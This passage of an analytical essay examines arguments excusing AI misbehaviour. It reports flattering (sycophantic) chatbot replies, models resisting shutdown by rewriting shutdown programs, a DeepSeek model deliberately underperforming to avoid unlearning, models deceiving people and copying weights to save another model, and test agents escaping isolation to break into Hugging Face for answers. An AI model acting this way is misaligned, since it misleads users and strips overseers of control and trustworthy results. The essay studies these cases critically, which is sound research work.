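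In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which forum readers had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. The table shows how the flattered participants' ratings differed from the others'. Making amends includes apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

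| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone of the reply nor the label changed these effects significantly. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

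Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. So people do prefer flattery, at least when asked straight after the conversation.

But the researchers told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some participants had probably behaved quite well in their disputes, and the critical chatbot condemned them anyway. The ratings therefore show that people prefer endorsement to condemnation, but not that they prefer it to a fair assessment. Similarly, the drop in willingness to make amends is relative to people whom a chatbot had just condemned. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that readers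 often took neutral replies as agreement.

### When more flattery makes a chatbot less popular

A later experiment included people who received no AI advice. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30 that included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting share prices. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some with a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, and some with nobody.

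The ordinary chatbot did take the user's side, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer. Even the one-sided chatbot mentioned some facts and counterarguments that people had not considered. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that it would push the two groups further apart.

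The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one, though it did not drive them apart compared with no advice. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter users about as much as users want, and do not conclude that people dislike sycophancy.

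This result is good news about the overall effect of AI advice, but the extra sycophancy removed part of the benefit. An adviser can be better than none and still help less than an honest one would have. The decisions were far less personal than the disputes Cheng and colleagues studied, and people may want support more when they discuss a quarrel with a sister than when they forecast a share price.

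### Liking an answer and being better off for it

"Users prefer it" can mean several things. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan to put her savings into a café. She expects 60 customers a day to spend £5 each, or £300 in total, but lists daily costs of £380. The chatbot praises her courage and her choice of location, and she presses the thumbs-up button, which records her preference at that moment.

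Her considered preference is what she would choose if she understood what each answer was worth to her. She would presumably rather hear that the plan loses £80 a day. Her interest is what is good for her, which probably includes keeping her savings. Sun similarly distinguishes in jasmi.news between what people say they want from AI and the responses they reward with a thumbs-up.

The more serious defence of sycophancy is that a company has no business overriding what adults choose. If the woman heard about the loss and decided to open the café anyway because she had always wanted one, it would be paternalistic for a chatbot to refuse to help. Her considered preference would conflict with her financial interest, but the decision would be hers. But telling her about the £80 only gives her information she needs to make that decision. The objection to paternalism is therefore a good reason to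 respect what people want on reflection, and a much weaker reason to defer to a thumbs-up from someone who doesn't know what the answer left out.

Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments seem to have been in her position. They often described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it was only repeating their own view. Someone who asks whether they were wrong is asking for a judgement, so a model that judges honestly is doing what they requested.

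Defenders are also right that people sometimes need validation. A man whose father has just died may say that he should have visited more often. He probably needs comfort more than an assessment of whether he is right. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, notes that users in mental health contexts experience kind, validating conversations with AI as positive. It also cites evidence that people talk for longer with chatbots that endorse their delusions. A company that measures only how long users stay, or how much they like the replies, can't tell whether its chatbot is comforting users or endorsing their delusions.

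A proposal from 2026 tries to separate them. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as a breakdown at the boundary between social support and independent judgement. A reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. The user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of themselves.
2. The model moves towards it, for example by agreeing, by praising the user or by leaving a mistake uncorrected.
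3. This costs the user accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that they should have received.

To check the third condition, Li and colleagues ask whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. That adviser would also have comforted the grieving man, so a kind reply to him passes. Changing an answer because the user gave good evidence also passes. The praise for the café fails, even if every compliment in it was true, because the adviser would have mentioned the £80.

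This seems a better definition than mere agreement because it allows for warmth. Its weakness is that two honest advisers might disagree about whether the grieving man should have moved abroad for work, and then the third condition gives no clear answer. Forum votes don't settle such questions either, since they reflect the values of the forum's users.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for what they call social sycophancy, by writing up each of 1,591 disputes from both sides. On average, the 11 models they tested told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of disputes. A model that does this is not judging the dispute, and graders can see that without knowing who was right. For claims that can be checked, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a benchmark that labels each user claim by its validity, its stakes and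 how open the question is. Graders can then separate appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

### Whether training or competition forces models to flatter

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people give higher ratings to agreeable answers and developers train models on those ratings. Cheng and colleagues examined sets of paired answers in which raters had marked the one they preferred. The results give this explanation some support, because raters slightly favoured some kinds of sycophancy. In answers to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user emotionally, compared with 33% of the rejected ones, and 58% avoided giving direct guidance, compared with 54%. Raters showed no significant preference for answers that accepted the user's assumptions.

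Yang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly, using three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, and then train it on people's preferences. The table gives average scores on a version of the ELEPHANT benchmark, where higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Model | After pretraining | After imitating example answers | After training on preferences | Final version |
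|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41% | 77% | 74% | 75% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 48% | 75% | 74% | 74% |

Nearly all of the increase came before the developers used any preference data. Across three benchmarks, training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. In those four, the average increase was 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices about training data may matter more than users' preferences. If so, "users prefer it" is a poor explanation of where the behaviour comes from, whether or not it excuses the behaviour.

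The developers of these small models did not train them on the reactions of hundreds of millions of users. In the GPT-4o episode, user feedback probably did contribute. People's preferences may also affect training earlier than the table suggests, if models that had already learned to please people wrote some of the example answers. But a developer chooses its examples, just as it chooses how much weight to give the thumbs-up button.

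The argument from competition is that a company whose model flatters less will lose customers. Both Sun and Cheng and colleagues treat this pressure as a reason to act. Sun calls sycophantic AI "inevitable" for roughly this reason, since technology companies release whatever increases engagement, but in the same essay calls GPT-4o's sycophancy bad and points out that OpenAI reduced it. Cheng and colleagues also think that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, and conclude that regulators should require companies to test models for sycophancy before releasing them.

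The pressure may also be weaker than they feared. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no tendency for newer models to be more sycophantic. Their deliberately sycophantic chatbot flattered users far more than any on the market, so companies could flatter users much more than they do. The experiment can't rule out stronger demand among other groups, such as lonely people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Even there, a company that flatters users to keep them as customers could stop but chooses not to.

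### How far sycophancy has fallen, and what the reduction costs

OpenAI said it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, and most of the ELEPHANT measures show a reduction. The first four rows below give the rate at which each model showed the behaviour minus a comparison rate, in percentage points. For the forum posts, the comparison is the rate among people who replied. For the doubtful assumptions, it is chance, which the researchers set at 50%. The last row is a percentage with nothing subtracted.

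| Behaviour | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Validating posters whom the forum judged to be in the wrong | 76 | 45 |
| Avoiding direct guidance to those posters | 87 | 25 |
| Accepting those posters' view of the situation | 34 | 41 |
| Accepting doubtful assumptions in other messages | 34 | 45 |
| Telling both sides of a dispute that they are not in the wrong | 40% | 22% |

GPT-5 was more direct and less effusive, but it accepted users' assumptions more often. Users notice gushing praise more easily than an unquestioned assumption, so a developer that responds to complaints about tone could remove the obvious flattery and leave the less noticeable sycophancy.

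Google's Gemini models haven't improved steadily either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for the 2.0 models to 1.83 for the 2.5 models, then fell to 1.48 for the 3.0 models, which was not significantly different from the 2.0 score.

Published figures may also understate how much sycophancy ordinary users see. Researchers usually test models through the interface for software developers, but most people use an app or a website, where the company adds its own instructions. Klem and Peters sent the same disputes through both routes to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic, with one large exception. DeepSeek's consumer version took both sides in 43% of disputes, compared with 82% through the developers' interface. Since the same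 company controls both routes, differences this large suggest that it could change the behaviour without building a new model.

Attempts to reduce sycophancy have had mixed results. Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to be less validating, less indirect and less accepting of the user's assumptions where appropriate, but it was bad at telling when this was appropriate. When the forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, GPT-4o's validation rose from 76 to 92 points above the human rate, while its acceptance of the poster's assumptions fell to 43 points below it. Rewriting the posts in the third person worked better, cutting validation to 32 points above the human rate, but acceptance of assumptions rose slightly. The researchers also retrained a small Llama model on examples of appropriate and inappropriate validation, which cut its validation from 58 points above the human rate to 3 below,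 but the same method barely helped with assumptions.

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model worse at accepting corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes tests in which either the user or a reliable source, such as a textbook, contradicted a model's answer to a factual question. Simple instructions to resist the user also made models less likely to accept corrections from the reliable source, and the two effects were closely correlated. This is a problem when, for example, a user pastes in this year's tax rates and wants the model to use them instead of the old ones it learned in training. The study tried only simple methods that involved no retraining, so better methods might avoid this side effect, but developers have to check for it.

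It is less clear how much reducing flattery would lower user satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with condemnation, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared today's level of flattery with a higher one. Neither study tested the chatbot a responsible developer would most want to know about, one somewhat franker than current models but still kind. Users might approve of it less in the moment but trust it more over several months, or they might simply leave. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, accepting that it would sometimes have to give up some approval.

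## Resisting shutdown: "the instructions were ambiguous"

In some experiments, AI models have interfered with a program that was about to switch them off. The models may have acted to preserve themselves, or they may have received conflicting instructions, to finish a task and to allow a shutdown, and misjudged which mattered more. For the best-known experiment, the evidence favours the second explanation. Excusing the interference because no clear order ruled it out is a further claim. It is a version of the "was not forbidden" argument and needs the same unstated premise.

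### The Palisade experiment

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI agents, reported in 2025 that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. The researchers gave models simple maths problems on an isolated test computer, and each model had to run a command to fetch the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the machine down. The model could make the request and leave its task unfinished, or it could interfere, for example by rewriting the shutdown program.

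The published version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models differed substantially in how often they interfered with the shutdown. The rate also depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow the shutdown was, and on where it appeared. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message, which surprised the researchers. Even with an explicit instruction not to interfere, some models did so in up to 97% of trials.

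Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives figures for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. With no instruction about shutdown, they resisted it 88% to 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Also telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". The 97% figure is higher than any of these, so it probably comes from trials with the instruction in the system prompt.

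### The DeepMind re-examination

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes an attempt to find the cause by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. The team built a similar test and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting tasks until it received the message "Done", and then submit all its answers. On its third request, it received a maths question and a warning that the next request would shut the machine down. If the model kept requesting tasks as instructed, it could never submit its answers.

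The team changed the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and counted how often Gemini complied immediately. Each row covers 1,000 runs.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| User says a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| User says shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, and to keep making requests | 100% |
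| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown message comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The last row is a control that removes the conflict between the task and the shutdown, and the resistance disappears. The condition in the fourth row should have provoked the most resistance from a model that valued its own survival, but Gemini complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

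A model that never resisted in 1,000 runs may still resist at a low rate. When an event never occurs in *n* independent runs, its true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which is 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for the two OpenAI models. The team accepts that resistance might appear in a larger sample or return in a modified version of the test.

The 7% in the first row makes Gemini look worse than it was. Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request for the next task as non-compliance, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini often tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the shutdown program. A user who wanted the answers might be glad of an early submission. But some runs in the second row are harder to defend, because the user had told Gemini to comply and it tried to rename the shutdown file or remove the file's permission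 to run.

The improvement from 84% to 100% came from two changes made together. The new wording gave shutdown priority, and it also told Gemini to keep making requests, because Gemini had sometimes made none and treated stopping work as the right way to accept a shutdown. Some of the failures in the second row were therefore attempts to obey, but the comparison doesn't show how many.

The team also read the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting. When Gemini didn't comply after an advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. It often suggested that the warning was a trick, or that getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. This idea appeared in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction and in 89% of those with one. So in the 1,000 runs in the second row, Gemini failed to comply about 142 times while suggesting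 that the shutdown might be part of the challenge, and about 18 times without suggesting it.

The changes to the prompt are better evidence of what produces a model's behaviour than its written reasoning, which is not always reliable. A small replication supports the results of those changes. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a one-week project that used Palisade's code to test o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. With DeepMind's wording, it resisted in none of 100 runs.

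### An accident is still a failure

The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a "survival drive" does. The team thinks the results mainly show accident risk, where unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended, rather than misalignment, by which it means the model pursuing an agenda of its own. It doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but says too many other factors influence the model's behaviour in this test to measure one.

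The same post says the original observation points to "a legitimate concern". Models can interpret instructions in surprising ways, and users and developers cannot be sure their instructions cover every situation an agent will meet. An agent acting in the real world could therefore do harm without any hidden agenda.

"Accident" here is a finding about who or what is responsible. Engineers would call an ambiguous prompt a specification fault, and harm that results from one is still a failure, even if nobody intended it.

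Palisade largely agrees with DeepMind about the motive. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish attributes the resistance to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than a proper survival drive. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. That would fit the evidence that reward-based training contributes to cheating on tests.

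Shorter accounts of DeepMind's work tend to keep the finding about motive and leave out the concern. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, described a model that had seemed to act to preserve itself but "was just really confused". Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, call the behaviour "an artifact of unclear instructions, not self-preservation". Nanda and a colleague advised that project. All three are describing the cause, not claiming that nothing went wrong. But a reader who sees only the short version could easily think they are, because people also say "it was only confused" to excuse behaviour.

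Gerson and Aditya explain why the motive matters. Suppose a developer catches a model adding a security hole to the code that monitors it. The developer should respond very differently to a model that misunderstood its instructions than to one that was trying to escape monitoring, but needs to close the hole in either case.

Their own experiments show how confusion can resemble self-preservation. They told DeepSeek R1 that they were determining whether it could be deployed, and gave it a document saying that a score above 50% in arithmetic would prevent deployment and lead to "unlearning". R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Its reasoning often treated the low score as what the researchers wanted. Two attempts to clarify their intent reduced the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. But both also made the consequences of a high score less prominent, so they may have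 removed a motive as well as the confusion.

Thorstad comes closer to defending the behaviour. He finds the high rates of resistance without an advance instruction unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. That makes the behaviour predictable, but not necessarily acceptable. He also says it isn't clear that resisting shutdown would be undesirable in every task. Because this point is about desirability, it could in principle show that there was no failure.

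He mainly argues that Palisade's experiment gives little support to a larger claim, that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiment was a single study of one harmless task, Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance under explicit instructions, and clearer instructions helped. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the experiment, but they don't settle whether Grok 4 behaved acceptably in the 72% of trials where it resisted after the user had told it to comply.

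### Staying on for the sake of the task

In the comments on DeepMind's post, one reader objected that the team had explained the behaviour with the same reasoning that worries people. Researchers had long predicted that AI systems would resist shutdown to achieve their goals, whether or not they valued survival in itself. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) explains that preventing shutdown can help agents achieve many different goals, and quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call such a subgoal "instrumentally convergent". A model that disables a shutdown program to finish its maths problems fits the prediction well.

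Thornley's formal argument, which Thorstad sets out, concerns an agent that can influence a shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone presses it with probability *g*. If the agent tries to prevent this, the probability falls to *f*. In a simplified version, the agent assigns a value *U* to staying on and *P* to shutting down, and chooses whatever has the higher expected value. By interfering it gains

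(*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*)

Suppose finishing the maths problems is worth 1 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0, and interfering cuts the chance of shutdown from 90% to 10%. Interfering then raises the expected value by 0.8, so the agent interferes even though it places no value on existing for its own sake.

Thornley assumes that the agent judges interference only by its results. If the agent instead assigns a penalty *c* to interference itself, it interferes only when the gain is greater than *c*. DeepMind's clearer wording can be understood as raising *c* above 0.8. The objector explains the data similarly, saying that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help but gives explicit instructions more weight. The gain from interfering remains, and would increase if the task mattered more or the agent became better at preventing shutdown.

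A member of the DeepMind team replied by distinguishing a narrow form of this reasoning from a general one. In the narrow form, a model infers that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task and acts on that. In the general form, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The narrow form is enough to explain the experiment. In the team member's view, a model that adopts whatever goal its prompt supplies is a dangerous tool, while one with a lasting goal of its own is "a dangerous agent in its own right". For the first kind of model, developers can add an instruction that shutdown always comes first.

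The objector replied that the danger doesn't require a lasting goal. If a model works out afresh in every session that staying on would help, the risk to people is about the same. The team member called this the crux and argued that if developers can set a model's goals in each session, they can also set constraints that override those goals. Whether such constraints would hold in more capable models is an empirical question that the maths test can't settle. Thorstad adds that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Self-preservation might serve one goal and conflict with another, so the system won't necessarily pursue it just because it serves one of them.

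A later experiment fits the task-completion explanation less well. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would shut down another AI model. All seven acted to preserve the other model. The researchers describe models deceiving people, disabling the shutdown and copying model weights elsewhere. Finishing the task meant letting the shutdown happen, so a drive to finish would favour compliance. The models may still have misread the situation or treated it as a puzzle. But DeepMind based its conclusion about motive on one kind of test, and this result is a reason to be cautious about extending that conclusion to others.

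### Fixing one instruction at a time

The same objector argued that developers cannot rely on adding an instruction for each kind of bad behaviour. DeepMind's wording would probably prevent a model from stopping its own shutdown, but it wouldn't prevent the model from reporting its user to the government, for example. The objector also expected the problem to grow as companies train models on longer tasks. Another commenter predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have removed the resistance, and that the prompt had to mention shutdown specifically.

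A member of the team agreed with that prediction, but blamed the strange situation, in which the model does not know what the user intends. In the comments, the team called clearer instructions a "sticking plaster" and said it used them to find out what caused the resistance in this test. It had never offered its wording as a general remedy. One member also argued that more capable models should better understand goals and constraints written in ordinary language.

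A commenter suggested giving a model its goal through further training, so that an instruction to shut down would conflict with the training instead of the prompt. The team expected this to make resistance stronger. If so, the success of a clearer prompt in the maths test may be little guide to stopping a model whose training has made it persistent.

The wording does show that someone who knew what to write could have prevented the behaviour in this test with almost no effort. DeepMind's researchers chose this wording after reading how Gemini had misunderstood earlier versions. Ordinary users won't have read a model's reasoning beforehand, and may not expect an agent working on maths problems to tamper with a shutdown program. Developers are better placed to prevent the problem for everyone, and the large differences between the thirteen models suggest that some developers have already done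 better than others.

### Resistance under explicit orders

Ambiguity is a weaker explanation when the order is explicit. In the BlueDot replication, the system prompt asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". That sentence makes clear that shutdown takes priority over the task, yet o4-mini resisted in about 15% of runs. Grok 4 resisted far more often under similarly clear orders. Ambiguity also doesn't readily explain why the instruction worked less well in the system prompt, since moving a sentence does not make it less clear.

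Google DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the experiment and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's wording. The team took this as further evidence that models are sensitive to how people instruct them, "perhaps overly so". It also argued that clearer wording greatly increased compliance in both sets of experiments, which would be unlikely if models had a strong and robust drive to survive.

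That is a good argument against a survival drive, but it stretches the meaning of "ambiguous". If we call an instruction ambiguous whenever a model fails to follow it, no amount of resistance could be evidence against that explanation. It would be more accurate to say that the model misjudged the situation and some clear instructions did not correct it.

Two analogies from the comments illustrate the difference. One reader compared the test to a maths quiz in which the teacher says that if someone comes to take your pen, you should let them. Few people would hide the pen. A member of the team compared it to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key to the next door will end the game early. Many players would assume the announcement was part of the game and look for a way to take the key without ending it.

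The escape room better describes what Gemini wrote in its reasoning, and it makes the behaviour easier to understand. Outside the laboratory, though, a company might one day send a genuine shutdown order to an agent that is deleting the wrong files. If the agent mistakes the order for a puzzle and works around it, the company loses control just when control matters most, however understandable the mistake.

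### Complying when orders conflict

The experiments are strong evidence that models in the maths test interfered with shutdown because they were trying to finish the task, or what they took to be the real task. Explaining this behaviour does not require assuming a survival drive. The experiments do not show what a system ought to do when its orders are unclear, because that depends on what people want from it and what could go wrong.

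One way to approach this is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that someone really wants the system to stop. If the system stops when nobody wanted it to, the cost is *a*, and if it carries on when someone did, the cost is *b*. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A model that stops by mistake in the maths test loses a few easily replaced answers. If ignoring a genuine order would be 99 times as bad, the model should stop whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the order is genuine. By this reasoning, a model that strongly suspects the order is a puzzle should still comply.

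The answer can change in settings where stopping could do more harm than continuing, such as when the system controls a patient's ventilator or the order comes from an intruder. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on them. Someone who thinks a model was right to resist could argue along these lines, but would have to show that stopping was the more harmful mistake, not just that the instructions were unclear.

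People can also disagree about what counts as compliance. If a model submits its finished answers and then allows the shutdown, it fails by DeepMind's measure and passes by Palisade's. An owner who wants to save work might prefer Palisade's standard, while one who needs to halt a dangerous action immediately would want DeepMind's. A model fails under either standard if it disables the shutdown program after its user has told it to allow the shutdown.

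## The Hugging Face break-in: "the models did what they were told"

In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Several experts said the models had not gone rogue, because they had only done what OpenAI asked. Most were arguing about motive or blame, and hardly any denied that something had gone wrong, though their claim sounds like the "was not forbidden" argument.

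### From the test environment to Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text known as a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without some of the safeguards that normally stop customers from using the models for hacking. OpenAI (2026) gave a first account on 21 July, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) followed on 26 August with a long technical report.

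Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model of similar size, played a smaller part. Each model ran as many separate agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another and from the internet.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents begin leaving one another messages on an internal server that supplies software, and some reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month. |
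| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing the server during an ExploitGym run. They advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity brings the server down. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet. |
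| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19–21 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to the agents. It connects them to Hugging Face on the 20th and says so publicly on the 21st. |

The agents got in by combining leaked credentials with software flaws that nobody had reported. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials for other internal systems, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public dataset.

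### What the models were asked to do

The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said much the same. *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (Mogull, 2026) describes an AI that "went rogue" to achieve its objective, not because it had turned against people.

Woodward was addressing whether the model had run amok. He added that its way of completing the task was "to cheat, basically". Someone who cheats in an exam has not done what the examiner wanted, so Woodward was denying that the model had rebelled, not that it had failed.

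Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, took a similar view in an interview for *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026). He said that the model followed its goal in an unexpected way but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". He would worry more about a model that pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. He also wanted outsiders to see more of what happens inside AI companies before something goes wrong.

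Oli Buckley, another cybersecurity professor, comes closer to denying that the model failed. "If there's a failure here," he told Live Science, it lies with the people who designed the test, relaxed the security controls and underestimated the model. But in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Buckley says the model treated the internet as one more obstacle, without the reverence a human would have shown. In that respect, the model behaved worse than a person would have, regardless of who should have foreseen it.

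The claim that the models did what they were told is probably false if taken literally. The public ExploitGym prompt names the server to attack and the weakness to use, and rules out success by an unrelated technique. OpenAI may have worded its own prompt differently, but an instruction to steal the answers would have defeated the purpose of the test.

Some agents also wrote in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task. One described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another noted that its instructions covered the assigned target and not Hugging Face, and it paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as permission. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". The agents that refused had the same sort of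 task as those that joined in, so the task did not force any agent to attack.

### OpenAI's carelessness

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues that no agent went rogue and that the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness". He explains that language models often produce strange plans for reaching a goal, and that in a test like this one a program carries out those plans with nobody checking them. A company that knows this should restrict the system carefully. Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings that its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

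Later evidence strengthened the charge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Staff traced the June alert to ExploitGym but let the run continue. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI could therefore have prevented the incident, or at least had a good chance of stopping it early.

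But anyone who accuses OpenAI of carelessness is assuming that breaking into Hugging Face was unacceptable behaviour that the company should have guarded against. Newport seems to accept this, since he writes that language models' plans are "often misaligned with our intentions". He is mainly moving the blame from the models to the company.

One of his arguments comes close to excusing the behaviour. He writes that getting round internet restrictions and hacking into servers are "exactly the kinds of things" that systems taking ExploitGym are designed to do. This explains why the models had the ability, but it doesn't make every server a fair target. A trainee locksmith has to pick a lock to pass an exam, but that doesn't entitle the trainee to break into the office where the examiner keeps the answers.

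Newport also thinks it makes no sense to attribute malicious intent to a language model. He may be right, but a system can fail without intending anything. His conclusion that most people have little to worry about is a separate claim about future risk. It depends partly on how careful other companies will be, because OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon.

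Timnit Gebru, who directs an AI research institute, is harsher about OpenAI. She complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of "what OpenAI just did" (The National, 2026). She is concerned that describing a model's misbehaviour can let its developer escape blame. That is a risk if people assume that only one party can be at fault, but they can consistently believe both that the models behaved badly and that OpenAI is answerable for it.

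### Misalignment that follows the instructions

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, because he assumes that the prompt didn't mention stealing answers from other companies. He counts the incident as misalignment anyway, writing, "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" His example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and obeys by turning the whole world into paperclips, killing everyone.

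Alexander therefore accepts the first premise of the "was not forbidden" argument but rejects its unstated premise, under which the paperclip maximiser would count as a success.

Alexander and Newport agree on more than their tone suggests. Alexander lists several mitigating facts, including that the test was about hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, and that it may have set up the environment badly. He also thinks none of this was conceptually new. They disagree about how alarming it is when a predictable problem occurs, and partly about the word "rogue". Alexander mentions Samuel Hammond's narrower definition, under which a rogue AI has escaped its servers and is evading human control. By that definition, Newport is right that no model went rogue, and Alexander can still be right that the models were misaligned.

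Alexander later changed his mind about whether the models had followed their instructions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he writes that they did not, because ExploitGym had asked them to use the intended method. But he thinks they did what their training had given them an incentive to do, "which is the whole problem". This second claim is about what caused the behaviour, and explains it in the same way that a flawed reward explains special-casing.

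The same post quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who said many people he knew had concluded from the incident that current methods of aligning models do not work. He warned against this conclusion because he suspected that OpenAI had not applied any alignment training to some of the models involved, in which case the incident could not show that such training fails. He was unsure whether such training would have prevented the break-in. His point concerns preventability and does not defend what the models did.

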